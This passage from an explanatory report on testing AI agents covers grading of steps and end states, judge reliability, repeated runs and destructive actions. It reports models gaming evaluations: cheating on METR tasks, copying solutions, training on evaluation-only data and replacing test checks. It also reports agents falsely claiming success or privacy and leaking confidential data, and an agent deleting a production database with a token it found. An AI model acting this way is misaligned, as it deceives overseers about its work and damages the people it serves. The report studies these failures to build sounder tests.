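The institutes' counts add up to 703 scored runs, of which 387 were fully correct. Only 189 of the correct runs were also fully safe, meaning that they met every applicable safety criterion for handling data. About half of the correct runs therefore failed at least one criterion, though most runs met most of them. The share of correct runs that were not fully safe was 67% for Model A, 31% for Model B and 58% for Model C.

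The contrast was sharpest in a task about a delayed laptop. The customer kept asking for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent wasn't allowed to reveal. In Singapore's environment, Models A and C completed the task correctly in all ten runs but were never fully safe. Model B was safe every time and fully correct in eight of the ten, so it was possible to help the customer without leaking anything.

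A test that checked only task completion would pass all 387 correct runs. Comparing end states, including outgoing messages, would catch many of the leaks in those runs.

The agents' reports of their own actions were again unreliable. In a refund task, an agent recognised that it mustn't tell the customer about her internal risk rating, but then included the rating in a message to her and reported that it had kept the rating private. Baek and colleagues conclude that graders should judge what an agent sent, regardless of what it appeared to understand.

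These rates also depend heavily on the test environment. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier round of testing with 11 tasks and a different set of models. In Singapore's runs, the best model was fully correct 64 times and also fully safe in 43 of those, so a third of its correct runs had a safety fault. In South Korea's runs, the same model was fully correct 37 times and also safe in 9 of those, so three-quarters of its correct runs had a safety fault. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their set-ups and in the programs around the model.

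### Whether cheating counts as success

A few rule-breaking runs can greatly change a result if they occur on the most important tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, encountered this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

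METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in a trial submission to learn about the secret tests for its program. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program. The estimated time horizon depends on what happens to these runs:

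| How METR treats the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three estimates. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This denies a model credit for answers it got by cheating, but may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating runs as successes assumes that the model could have solved the task honestly every time. Leaving these runs out avoids both assumptions, but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

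METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, which makes 270 hours hard to believe as a measure of ability. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having found the cheating, because all three methods would count an undetected case as a success.

### Newer models and the best of many runs

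Studies from later in 2026 suggest that the problem persists with newer models, but how often it occurs depends on the test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined records from 15 agent tests for shortcuts that undermined the result. It found none in the runs it examined from five of the tests, but in one test of scientific problems, 331 of 494 runs used a shortcut. In most of those runs, the agent found the paper that the problem came from and copied its solution. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 both did this. For some of the other tests, the study examined only runs that already looked suspicious, so its percentages don't show how common shortcuts are across agent tests.

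Some tests put the goal and the rule in direct conflict. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether security-testing agents stay within their authorised targets, the automatic check of outcomes missed 331 of 558 violations. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gives agents ordinary work, including tasks where they can fully reach the goal only by breaking a stated rule. Such tests can show what an agent does under pressure, but not how many successes in everyday work involve a broken rule.

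Rule-breaking can matter even when it is rare. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) had coding agents build prediction models in 312 runs and found violations of the data rules in ten, about 3%. In five of these, the agent had trained its model on a labelled file meant only for evaluation. All five scored higher (0.786 to 0.829) than the best run that followed the rules (0.770).

Developers often run an agent several times and keep the best result. If they choose by score alone, they will pick a run of this kind whenever there is one. Four of the five came from the same combination of agent program and model, which had 52 runs. At that rate, a developer who ran that combination ten times and kept the highest-scoring run would choose one that misused the file about 55% of the time.

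## Whether steps can be judged fairly and accurately

A tester who scores the action history can write a rule that fails good work, or misread a run and apply a good rule wrongly. Developers who prefer to score results mostly worry about bad rules.

### The objection to prescribed steps

A grader that requires one fixed sequence of steps fails good runs that take another route, which is one reason some testers score the end state. Fixed sequences may penalize better agents most, because those agents find more routes that the designer didn't think of. If the travel company required every agent to repeat the steps of run A, it would also have to revise the list whenever the tools changed.

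Scoring agents against a list of steps can also reward those that only appear to comply. If a test checks only whether the agent called the identity tool, an agent can pass by calling it and ignoring the result. A developer who trained agents on that score would teach them to make the call whether or not it protected the customer.

Anthropic raises the first of these worries in its guide to agent tests. It says the common instinct to check for particular tool calls in the right order is "too rigid", and that "it's often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks, but still suggests looser checks of the steps, such as having a language model assess whether they solved the problem safely.

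Anthropic objects to tests that require a fixed sequence of steps, but it accepts requiring some individual steps, as its sample test for a refund agent shows. The test requires a call that verifies the customer's identity, a refund of no more than 100 dollars and a call that sends a confirmation. It also checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Anthropic offers the sample to illustrate the available graders, not as a minimum standard.

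One of the guide's examples also applies to end-state scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one. τ²-bench relies mainly on the end state, so the designer had failed to foresee a good result as well as a good route. The airline, however, might not consider using the loophole good work.

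### Scripts, preconditions and prohibitions

A *script* specifies what the agent must do and in what order, while a *precondition* specifies only what must be true before a particular action. Preconditions and prohibitions leave the agent free to do everything else its own way.

Suppose the travel company's agent can find a booking by its number or by the customer's e-mail address, and can cancel and refund with two separate tools or one combined tool. An evaluator could compare the agent's steps with a script in which it checks the customer's identity, finds the booking by number, cancels it and issues the refund. Or the evaluator could apply the two rules from the action-history section, which require an identity check before any change and allow only one cancellation and one refund.

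| What the agent does | Script | Two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Checks identity, finds the booking by number, cancels, refunds | Pass | Pass |
| Checks identity, finds the booking by e-mail address, refunds, cancels | Fail | Pass |
| Checks identity, finds the booking by number, cancels and refunds with the combined tool | Fail | Pass |

The script fails two of the three good runs. It also protects no better than the two rules, which fail run E too, where the agent skipped the identity check.

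The run that used the combined tool passes only because the rules refer to changes in the data. A rule requiring a call to the separate refund tool would have failed it. A rule requiring a call to the identity tool would also fail an agent whose customer a colleague had just verified by phone. The company should therefore state the condition it cares about, that somebody has verified this customer, and list the evidence it accepts. It also has to leave out rules that don't matter, such as the ban on combining text with a tool call, which produced most of the violations AgentPex reported for Claude.

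In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs and found that short lists of rules have gaps. The runs take place at a simulated support desk with seven tools, where a fixed script handles each refund request correctly. A program then changes one step and replays the run. This gives 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

Eight coded rules caught every example of four faults: a refund without an eligibility check, a refund of the wrong amount, a policy lookup for an invented product, and stopping early. They missed every example of the other two faults: looking up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, and adding an invented promise to the reply.

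Mohammadi then wrote a rule that required the whole sequence of tools. It caught all 50 cases of the repeated lookup and passed every correct run. But the correct runs all came from the same script, so this didn't test whether the rule was fair to other routes. When a language model handled the requests, the sequence rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the eight rules had passed. Some of the 27 may have contained real faults, since the eight rules couldn't detect a skipped policy lookup, but a company would have to investigate more than half of the 47 runs. A precondition that the agent read the policy before issuing a refund would catch the same planted fault in refund cases without restricting the other steps.

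### Judges against coded checks

When rules are too vague for a program to check, testers often rely on a language-model judge. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares such judges and coded checks with human experts. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by web agents on five tests for success, side effects and pointless repetition. On a subset that two experts labelled separately, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time, so even the experts' labels involve some judgement.

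The comparison measures *precision*, the share of runs an evaluator accepts that actually succeeded, and *recall*, the share of successful runs the evaluator accepts. None of the 12 judges had a precision above 70%. The best, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The tests' own coded checks had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. About 30% of the runs the GPT-4o judge accepted had therefore failed, compared with 16% for the coded checks, but the coded checks rejected 44% of the successful runs.

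Many of those false fails came from strict matching. One task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence failed because the check accepted only the words "Acadia National Park". The checks mostly cover answers and end states, so this result provides little evidence about coded rules for judging steps, but it shows that a program can be as unfair as a script.

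The errors also changed the comparison between agents:

| Agent | Success rate, experts | Success rate, GPT-4o judge | Success rate, coded checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The coded checks scored Qwen higher than GPT-4o, although experts found GPT-4o clearly better. The judge ranked the models in the same order as the experts, but it scored Qwen 9.4 points higher than they did and Llama only 0.5 points higher.

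Judges did much worse on side effects, the question closest to scoring the steps, with precision ranging from about 7% to 14%. The GPT-4o judge found 92% of the runs with side effects, but only 7.7% of the runs it flagged had any. That is barely better than the 6.5% precision of flagging every run, since the published figures imply that 72 of the 1,106 test runs had side effects.

Judges often relied on the agent's account of its own work. In one run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge reported the purchase as complete. Lù and colleagues used models that are now old, but newer studies found similar problems. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges misclassified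 9% to 24% of runs by phone agents, and in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* no judge was good at detecting false success.

*OmniStepBench* (2026) used a second judge to review positive scores that showed certain warning signs. It found 143 scores that the record of the run didn't support, most often because the agent had got stuck in a loop. Many of the original judges had mistaken plausible text for completed work. The review relied on another model, and because it covered only positive scores, it doesn't measure how often judges fail good runs.

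A judge's instructions affect which faults it catches. Mohammadi told a fairly small model, Qwen2.5 14B, to check each step against the written procedure. It flagged all 200 planted faults that left the agent's reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs, but it missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. In one case, the reply claimed that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, which nothing in the record mentioned. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run. A judge that reads every step may still fail to check the final answer, so testers should ask it about the answer separately.

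Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. When a language model handled the requests, the judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that failed the coded checks. Most of the runs it missed ended early with a reply that sounded like a solution.

### What a 90% accurate judge gets wrong

Suppose 20% of an agent's runs contain a violation, and a judge is right 90% of the time on both good and bad runs. In 1,000 runs, the results would be:

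| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the run | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Judge passes the run | 20 | 720 | 740 |

The judge flags 260 of the 1,000 runs, and 80 of those flags (31%) are wrong. If only 5% of runs contained a violation, it would flag 45 bad runs and 95 good ones, so 68% of its flags would be wrong. That share would rise even though the judge was just as accurate, because there would be more good runs for it to misjudge.

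Many of a judge's flags could be wrong even if it raised no false alarms in testing. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but a sample of that size is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At a rate of 3.6%, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be right.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total. She subtracts the false-alarm rate of 0.10 from the judge's flag rate of 0.26, then divides by 0.80, the difference between its flag rates on bad and good runs, to get the true violation rate of 0.20. But this doesn't tell her which of the 260 flagged runs were good. It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every agent, which the results for Qwen and Llama make doubtful. A judge's flag is therefore better treated as a reason to read the run than as proof of a violation.

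### End-state checks make mistakes too

The problems with judging steps are a weaker argument for end-state scoring because end-state checks can be unreliable too. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent tests and found that seven had flaws in how they decided whether a task had succeeded. Their do-nothing agent exposed a severe case.

The idle agent scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. It passed the tasks where a good agent would refuse the request, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. On the shop tasks, it scored 6%. Because the idle agent behaves the same way every time, its *pass^k* on the airline tasks stays at 38% however often the tester repeats them.

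Another useless agent, which put all the data in its reply, scored 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on shop tasks. It gained the extra points on tasks where the test looked for a short piece of text anywhere in the reply. An agent that reads the ticket's terms and refuses passes the same tasks honestly, so these results don't mean that other agents earned 38 points of their scores by doing nothing. But comparing the databases doesn't distinguish an agent that read the terms from the idle one.

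Researchers have since corrected many other faults in the test. According to Princeton's page on *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. In some of the excluded tasks, the answer key required a cancellation that the policy forbade. The project page for *tau2 bench* reports more than 75 fixes, such as removing wrong expected actions and clarifying ambiguous instructions. The maintainers of the test, which Yao and colleagues began, named the corrected version τ³-bench in March 2026 and have marked the original as outdated.

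Even with a corrected answer key, an agent that does nothing can pass the tasks that call for a refusal. The end state alone doesn't distinguish refusing from doing nothing, so the tester also has to check the action history to confirm that the agent looked up the ticket, and the final answer to confirm that it told the customer no.

Outcome checks also produce false fails. In OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, 13 of 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's measured success on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. One check had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed faults in the test and used a less restrictive agent program, so bad grading may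 not explain the whole increase.

### How to test an evaluator

A tester can look for these errors before relying on a score. She can begin by running agents that can't do the job, such as one that does nothing and one that repeats all the data it can find. Any task they pass needs a stricter check. An unexpectedly high success rate is also a warning. In CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, agents kept passing tasks that required them to make a website contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could contact the server directly. When the researchers blocked this, success rates fell by 10%.

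Next, the tester submits solutions that she knows are correct. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, to prove that the task is possible and that the graders accept a correct solution. One solution isn't enough, because a grading script will always accept the route its author had in mind. The tester should add other routes, such as refunding before cancelling, and other valid end states, such as a different aisle seat.

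She then plants known faults in the correct runs. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists several that testers can create automatically: swapping one tool for another, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, removing a required value from a call, and altering a tool's result. For the travel company, she could delete the identity check or add a change to another customer's record. Where possible, she should replay the run after each edit so the later results match what the system would have returned.

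The share of planted faults that an evaluator flags can be misleading. A small judge in Mohammadi's test, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct ones. Another judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in the four types that left the reply unchanged, although it had no way to detect them. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from and reports

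flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the matching correct runs

For those four types of fault, the difference was zero. The judge had rated some of the replies poorly whether or not the run was faulty.

People also have to read some real runs, since planted faults don't cover everything agents do. The sample should include runs the evaluator passed as well as runs it failed, because reading only the failed runs can reveal false fails but not false passes. Cao and colleagues, for example, checked GPT-5's verdicts mostly on runs it had already marked as corrupt. Readers should judge each run before they see the evaluator's verdict, so that it doesn't influence them.

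The tester should report false passes and false fails separately, and say what each percentage is a share of. In the example of the 90% accurate judge, the 20 false passes are 10% of the bad runs but only 2.7% of the runs the judge passed. A company can use the first figure to estimate how many violations the judge will miss, and the second to decide how far to trust a pass.

### Incomplete and editable logs

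An accurate judge with a fair rule can still reach the wrong verdict if the log is incomplete. If the travel company's log contains no identity check, the agent may have skipped it or the logging program may have failed to record it. Counting every missing entry as a violation would fail some good runs, and ignoring missing entries would pass runs like E. A third verdict, "cannot tell", avoids both errors, and Anthropic advises letting judges answer "Unknown" when they lack information. The tester can check whether an evaluator uses this verdict by deleting an entry from the log of a good run.

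A log may also record a command that never ran. Some attacks in CVE-Bench work by making a database pause, and the test looked for the pause command in the database log. But an agent could pass by writing the command where the database would not execute it. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw had overstated performance by 32.5%. Measuring the delay would have given better evidence that the attack worked.

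If an agent can edit the evidence used to judge it, it can pass without doing the work. SWE-Lancer, a test of programming agents, kept its checking programs in a password-protected archive that the agent couldn't read but could replace. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could swap in a check that always passed and score 100% without solving any tasks. An agent could also replace a log stored in the same place.

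The company should therefore keep the logs and checking programs on a system that the agent can't write to, and have the tools, not the agent, create the log entries. It can then compare the log with the state difference. If a refund appears in only one of them, the tester should find out why before scoring the run. The identity check changes no data, so this comparison can't cover it, but the company could have the identity service keep its own record and compare that with the log.

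## Repeated runs and damage that cannot be undone

Even an accurate verdict covers only one run, and an agent that refunds one customer correctly may cancel the wrong booking for the next. When an agent only answers questions, a bad attempt does little harm, because the user can ignore the answer and ask again. An agent that writes data can leave the system in a worse state than before, so a company needs to know how often the agent fails and how bad its worst failures are.

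### Retrying from a clean copy

Test environments make retrying look safer than it is. *pass@k* relies on the tester resetting the data before every attempt, but companies don't reset their live databases each time an agent fails.

Suppose the travel company's agent issues the 120-dollar refund, crashes before it cancels the March booking, and starts again. In a test, the second attempt would begin with no refund, but in real use the first refund already exists, and an agent that doesn't check for it will pay the customer twice. Restoring last night's backup would erase the records of both refunds and every booking other customers have made since, but it wouldn't recover the money.

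Let *p* be the chance of success from clean data and *q* the chance of success after a failed attempt. The chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is

in a test: *p* + (1 − *p*) × *p*

in use: *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

The chance of success on the original data, *p*, equals the chance of success on a retry after a failure, *q*, only if the failed attempt does not make the task harder. Suppose *p* is 75% and leftover changes reduce *q* to 40%. A test that resets the data between two attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success, but a company that retries on the changed data would have an 85% chance.

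Failed runs often leave changes behind. *One Success Isn't Reliability* examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models in Thinkingbox, its test of business workflows, and found that 43% had left side effects in the database.

A retry also depends on somebody noticing the failure. In 67% of those failed runs, the agent called a tool that changes data, ended the conversation normally and received no explicit error from its last tool call. A company relying on those signals to detect failures would have had no reason to try again. *pass@k* is more useful when people can check several attempts and discard the bad ones, such as when an agent writes a program in a private copy of the code.

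### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a tester runs a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed. For any *k* up to *n*, the standard estimates are

*pass@k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

*pass^k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The formulas consider every group of *k* runs that the tester could have drawn from the *n*. The estimate of *pass^k* is the share of groups in which all the runs succeeded, and the estimate of *pass@k* is the share in which at least one did.

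If 15 of a task's 20 runs succeeded, there are 1,140 possible groups of three runs. All three runs succeeded in 455 of these groups, so *pass^3* is 39.9%. At least one run succeeded in 1,130 of them, so *pass@3* is 99.1%. The tester then averages each figure over all the tasks.

A simpler estimate of *pass^k* is (*c*/*n*)^*k*, which gives 42.2% here, but it is too high on average. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, so its true *pass^2* is 25%. In two runs, it has a 25% chance of succeeding twice, which gives an estimate of 1, and a 50% chance of succeeding once, which gives 0.25. The average estimate is 0.25 + 0.125, or 37.5%. The standard formula gives 1 for two successes and 0 otherwise, so its average is the correct 25%.

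### Twenty attempts at 507 tasks

Thinkingbox gave 18 models the same 507 tasks, 20 times each, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. The tasks come from five fictitious organisations: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. Tasks take about four to nine actions on average, depending on the organisation. A run passes only if every check passes. A program compares the final database with the one correct end state. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks whether the agent told the user something it had to disclose or revealed something it had to withhold.

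| Model | One attempt | At least one of 20 | All 20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 31 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 54 | 38 |

Claude Opus 5 completes 66.50% of tasks on one attempt, but only 47.53% (241 of 507) on all 20. The drop would have been far larger if the model had been equally likely to fail every task. With an independent 66.5% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03%, and Opus 5 would probably not have completed any of the 507 tasks all 20 times.

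Opus 5's failures are concentrated on particular tasks. The 106 tasks it never passed account for 2,120 of its roughly 3,400 failed runs, or 62%. On the 160 tasks with mixed results, it succeeded in about 60% of runs. At least 75 of the 106 tasks were possible, because Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once.

For Opus 5, retrying from clean data could help only with the 160 mixed tasks. Qwen3.8-27B had mixed results on 415. It solved 89.35% of all tasks at least once, but its *pass^20* was only 10.93%. A company using Qwen3.8-27B would have to check nearly every run, because it could rarely tell from the type of task whether the agent had succeeded.

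The single-attempt score doesn't show this difference in consistency. GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.4 on one attempt but much better at succeeding on all 20. If a company sends its agent unrelated requests like these, the single-attempt rate is still the best guide to how many the agent will complete, which favours GPT-5.4. If the company can find out which tasks Astra handles and give the others to people, Astra may be the better choice. Repetition also separated Opus 5 from GPT-5.4, as their 95% confidence intervals overlap on one attempt but are far apart on all 20.

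The figures for all 20 attempts may not be fully comparable. *One Success Isn't Reliability* describes them as simple estimates, (*c*/20)^20, where *c* is the number of passes. It uses this formula because the standard one gives no credit for a task passed 19 times out of 20, whereas the simple one counts such a task as 0.36 of a success. But the figure for Opus 5 is exactly 241/507, the share of tasks it passed every time, which is what the standard formula would give. If the other models are scored the same way, Astra gets 45.6%, GPT-5.4 25.2% and Qwen 7.5%. The ranking stays the same, but Opus 5's lead grows slightly.

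### How the runs failed

A program sorted the failed runs into four types. The percentages are averages over 14 models:

- **Tool usage (79.9%)**: the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or a failed search.
- **Wrong state update (10.3%)**: the agent changed data, but the result was wrong.
- **Incomplete user resolution (7.0%)**: the agent attempted the work but ended with an unfinished or contradictory reply.
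- **No state-changing action (2.9%)**: the agent gathered the information but never made the required change.

In one tool-usage failure, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal program asked for write access after a promotion. The bank's policy required a new access request. The agent instead tried to grant the access directly. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access, and the agent never recovered from it.

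The program checks for tool-usage failures first, so it counts a run with an unrecovered error as a tool-usage failure even if the agent also changed the wrong record. The 10.3% figure therefore understates how often agents wrote bad data. In the comparison of databases across 12 models, 78% of the failed runs had a wrong value in at least one field.

The scores might be different with real customers. A language model plays the customer, with instructions to cooperate, keep the same goal and stick to the facts it was given. Real customers forget things and change their minds. Automated judges also flagged 6.3% of the simulated customers' replies for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. The judges flagged 1.7% of the replies in conversations with Opus 5, so bad replies are unlikely to explain why Opus 5 failed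 the same tasks every time.

### One wrong record, many failed tasks

Thinkingbox restores the data between runs, so an error in one run can't affect the next, but in real use it could. Run C put the wrong phone number in another customer's record. If the data weren't restored, the next agent that needed to confirm that customer's identity might call a stranger.

In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm a single wrong record can do when coding agents keep notes between tasks. The notes might record, for example, which branches (separate lines of a program's versions) are protected. Teams protect important branches against force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history. If an agent's notes wrongly list a branch as unprotected, the agent may try to force-push to it.

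The main experiment had 150 tasks, and in 25 of them the right response was to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol planned the actions. Peng and colleagues changed one note and kept everything else the same.

| The note | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Deleting the wrong note prevented most of the unsafe actions but did little to restore performance, because the agent needed the information. Asking a person to approve each action prevented all unsafe actions, but only 36.0% of outcomes were correct. Rejecting a bad action leaves the wrong note in place, so the agent may use it again in its next plan.

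Peng and colleagues then ran 32 sequences of four tasks. Between tasks they cleared the conversation and the files but kept the notes. With correct notes, the agent completed 91.7% of the second, third and fourth tasks correctly and safely. With a wrong note, it completed 1.0%, or one task in 96.

Before the agent acts, their remedy, also called StateWise, changes or removes one note at a time to see whether the planned action changes. If the action changes, StateWise checks that note by looking up the current facts or asking the developer, then saves any correction and has the agent plan again. With StateWise, the agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks, about the same as when its notes were correct from the start.

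These experiments don't show how often agents fail this way in practice, because Peng and colleagues planted the wrong notes in tasks that depended on them. In 100 real coding sessions, they also found 40 possible cases in which outdated information led to a failure, a user's correction or an unsafe change. A language model identified the cases, and the later check covered only the passages the model cited and their order. Still, the sequences suggest a useful test, in which a developer runs several related tasks without restoring the data, then compares the results with those from clean copies.

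### Rare failures with large costs

A success rate counts a lost database and a misspelt name equally, as one failure each. To compare agents by the harm they do, a tester needs the expected loss per run:

expected loss = sum over all kinds of failure of (chance of the failure × its cost)

Suppose one agent fails in 2% of runs, and each failure costs 20 dollars to fix. Its expected loss is 40 cents per run. A second agent makes such errors in only 1% of runs, but once in 10,000 runs it deletes the company's database, which costs a million dollars. Its success rate is higher, at 98.99%, but its expected loss is 100.20 dollars per run. A test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of including no deletions, in which case the more dangerous agent will look better.

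PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had its database deleted in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent deleted the live database and its backups in a single call to Railway, the company that hosted them. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent had run into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed deletions.

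The Verge warns that some of these details come from the chatbot itself. Crane also published a written explanation in which the agent admitted that it broke explicit rules and guessed instead of checking. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because agents' accounts of their own work are often wrong.

Weak safeguards made the damage worse. According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, Crane complained that Railway's interface required no confirmation and didn't restrict the token to one environment. The same call also deleted the recent backups. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway has since added a delay before deletions. This would give a customer time to reverse such a mistake.

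PocketOS at first had to fall back on a three-month-old backup. Railway later restored the lost data from off-site copies. A database comparison would therefore have shown a total loss just after the deletion, but little or no loss after the recovery. Restoring the data couldn't undo the disruption to rental firms, which had been without reservations and other records they needed over a weekend. A test of severity should therefore measure both how much data remains lost and how long people had to work without it.

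### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a company wants to be confident that an agent will cause such a deletion in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. At 1,000 requests a day, that rate would still mean one deletion every ten days on average. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no deletions in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any rate that would make a clean test less than 5% likely. The highest rate she can't rule out satisfies

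(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 clean runs, nearly three times as many as Thinkingbox gave each model. The table also applies to single tasks. Opus 5 passed 241 tasks in all 20 runs, but 20 successes on any one task are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%.

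The rule describes the best case. It assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the agent's real work, so repeating the same 507 tasks 60 times wouldn't be enough. If the tester's checks detect only half of all deletions, the bound doubles. If the test environment has no backups for the agent to delete, 30,000 clean runs provide no evidence about whether the agent would delete real ones. A new version of the model may also behave differently, in which case the old runs don't show how often it deletes data.

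Testers need fewer runs if they concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the company's tasks gives the agent a reason to delete something important, and that the agent never does so otherwise. Then 300 runs in such situations without a harmful deletion would indicate a rate of at most about 1% there, and about 1 in 10,000 overall. This works only if testers know how common these situations are and include every kind. PocketOS, for example, might not have thought to include a task with faulty credentials.

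### OpenAI's tests for destructive actions

OpenAI uses targeted tests of this kind. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a coding model, explains that an ordinary request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that permanently delete files. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the run. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also built a test that checks whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions.

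OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives results for three models and adds a harder test, based on long runs, in which the model has to undo its own changes and leave the user's work alone. The technology blog bayesiansapien (2026) reports secondhand figures for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Reverts its own work perfectly (long runs) | Preserves the user's work (long runs) |
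|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The training seems to have helped GPT-5.3-Codex on the original test, but the model did worse than its predecessor on the long runs. A good score in one dangerous situation is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave in another. Later models did much better on the long runs, although even GPT-5.5 scored only 0.57 for preserving the user's work.

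If the first column is the share of test cases without a destructive action, GPT-5.5 did something destructive in one case out of ten. The test puts the model in situations chosen for their risk, and OpenAI doesn't say how common they are in real use, so this rate can't be applied to ordinary runs. The scores also don't show how much data the model destroyed in each case.

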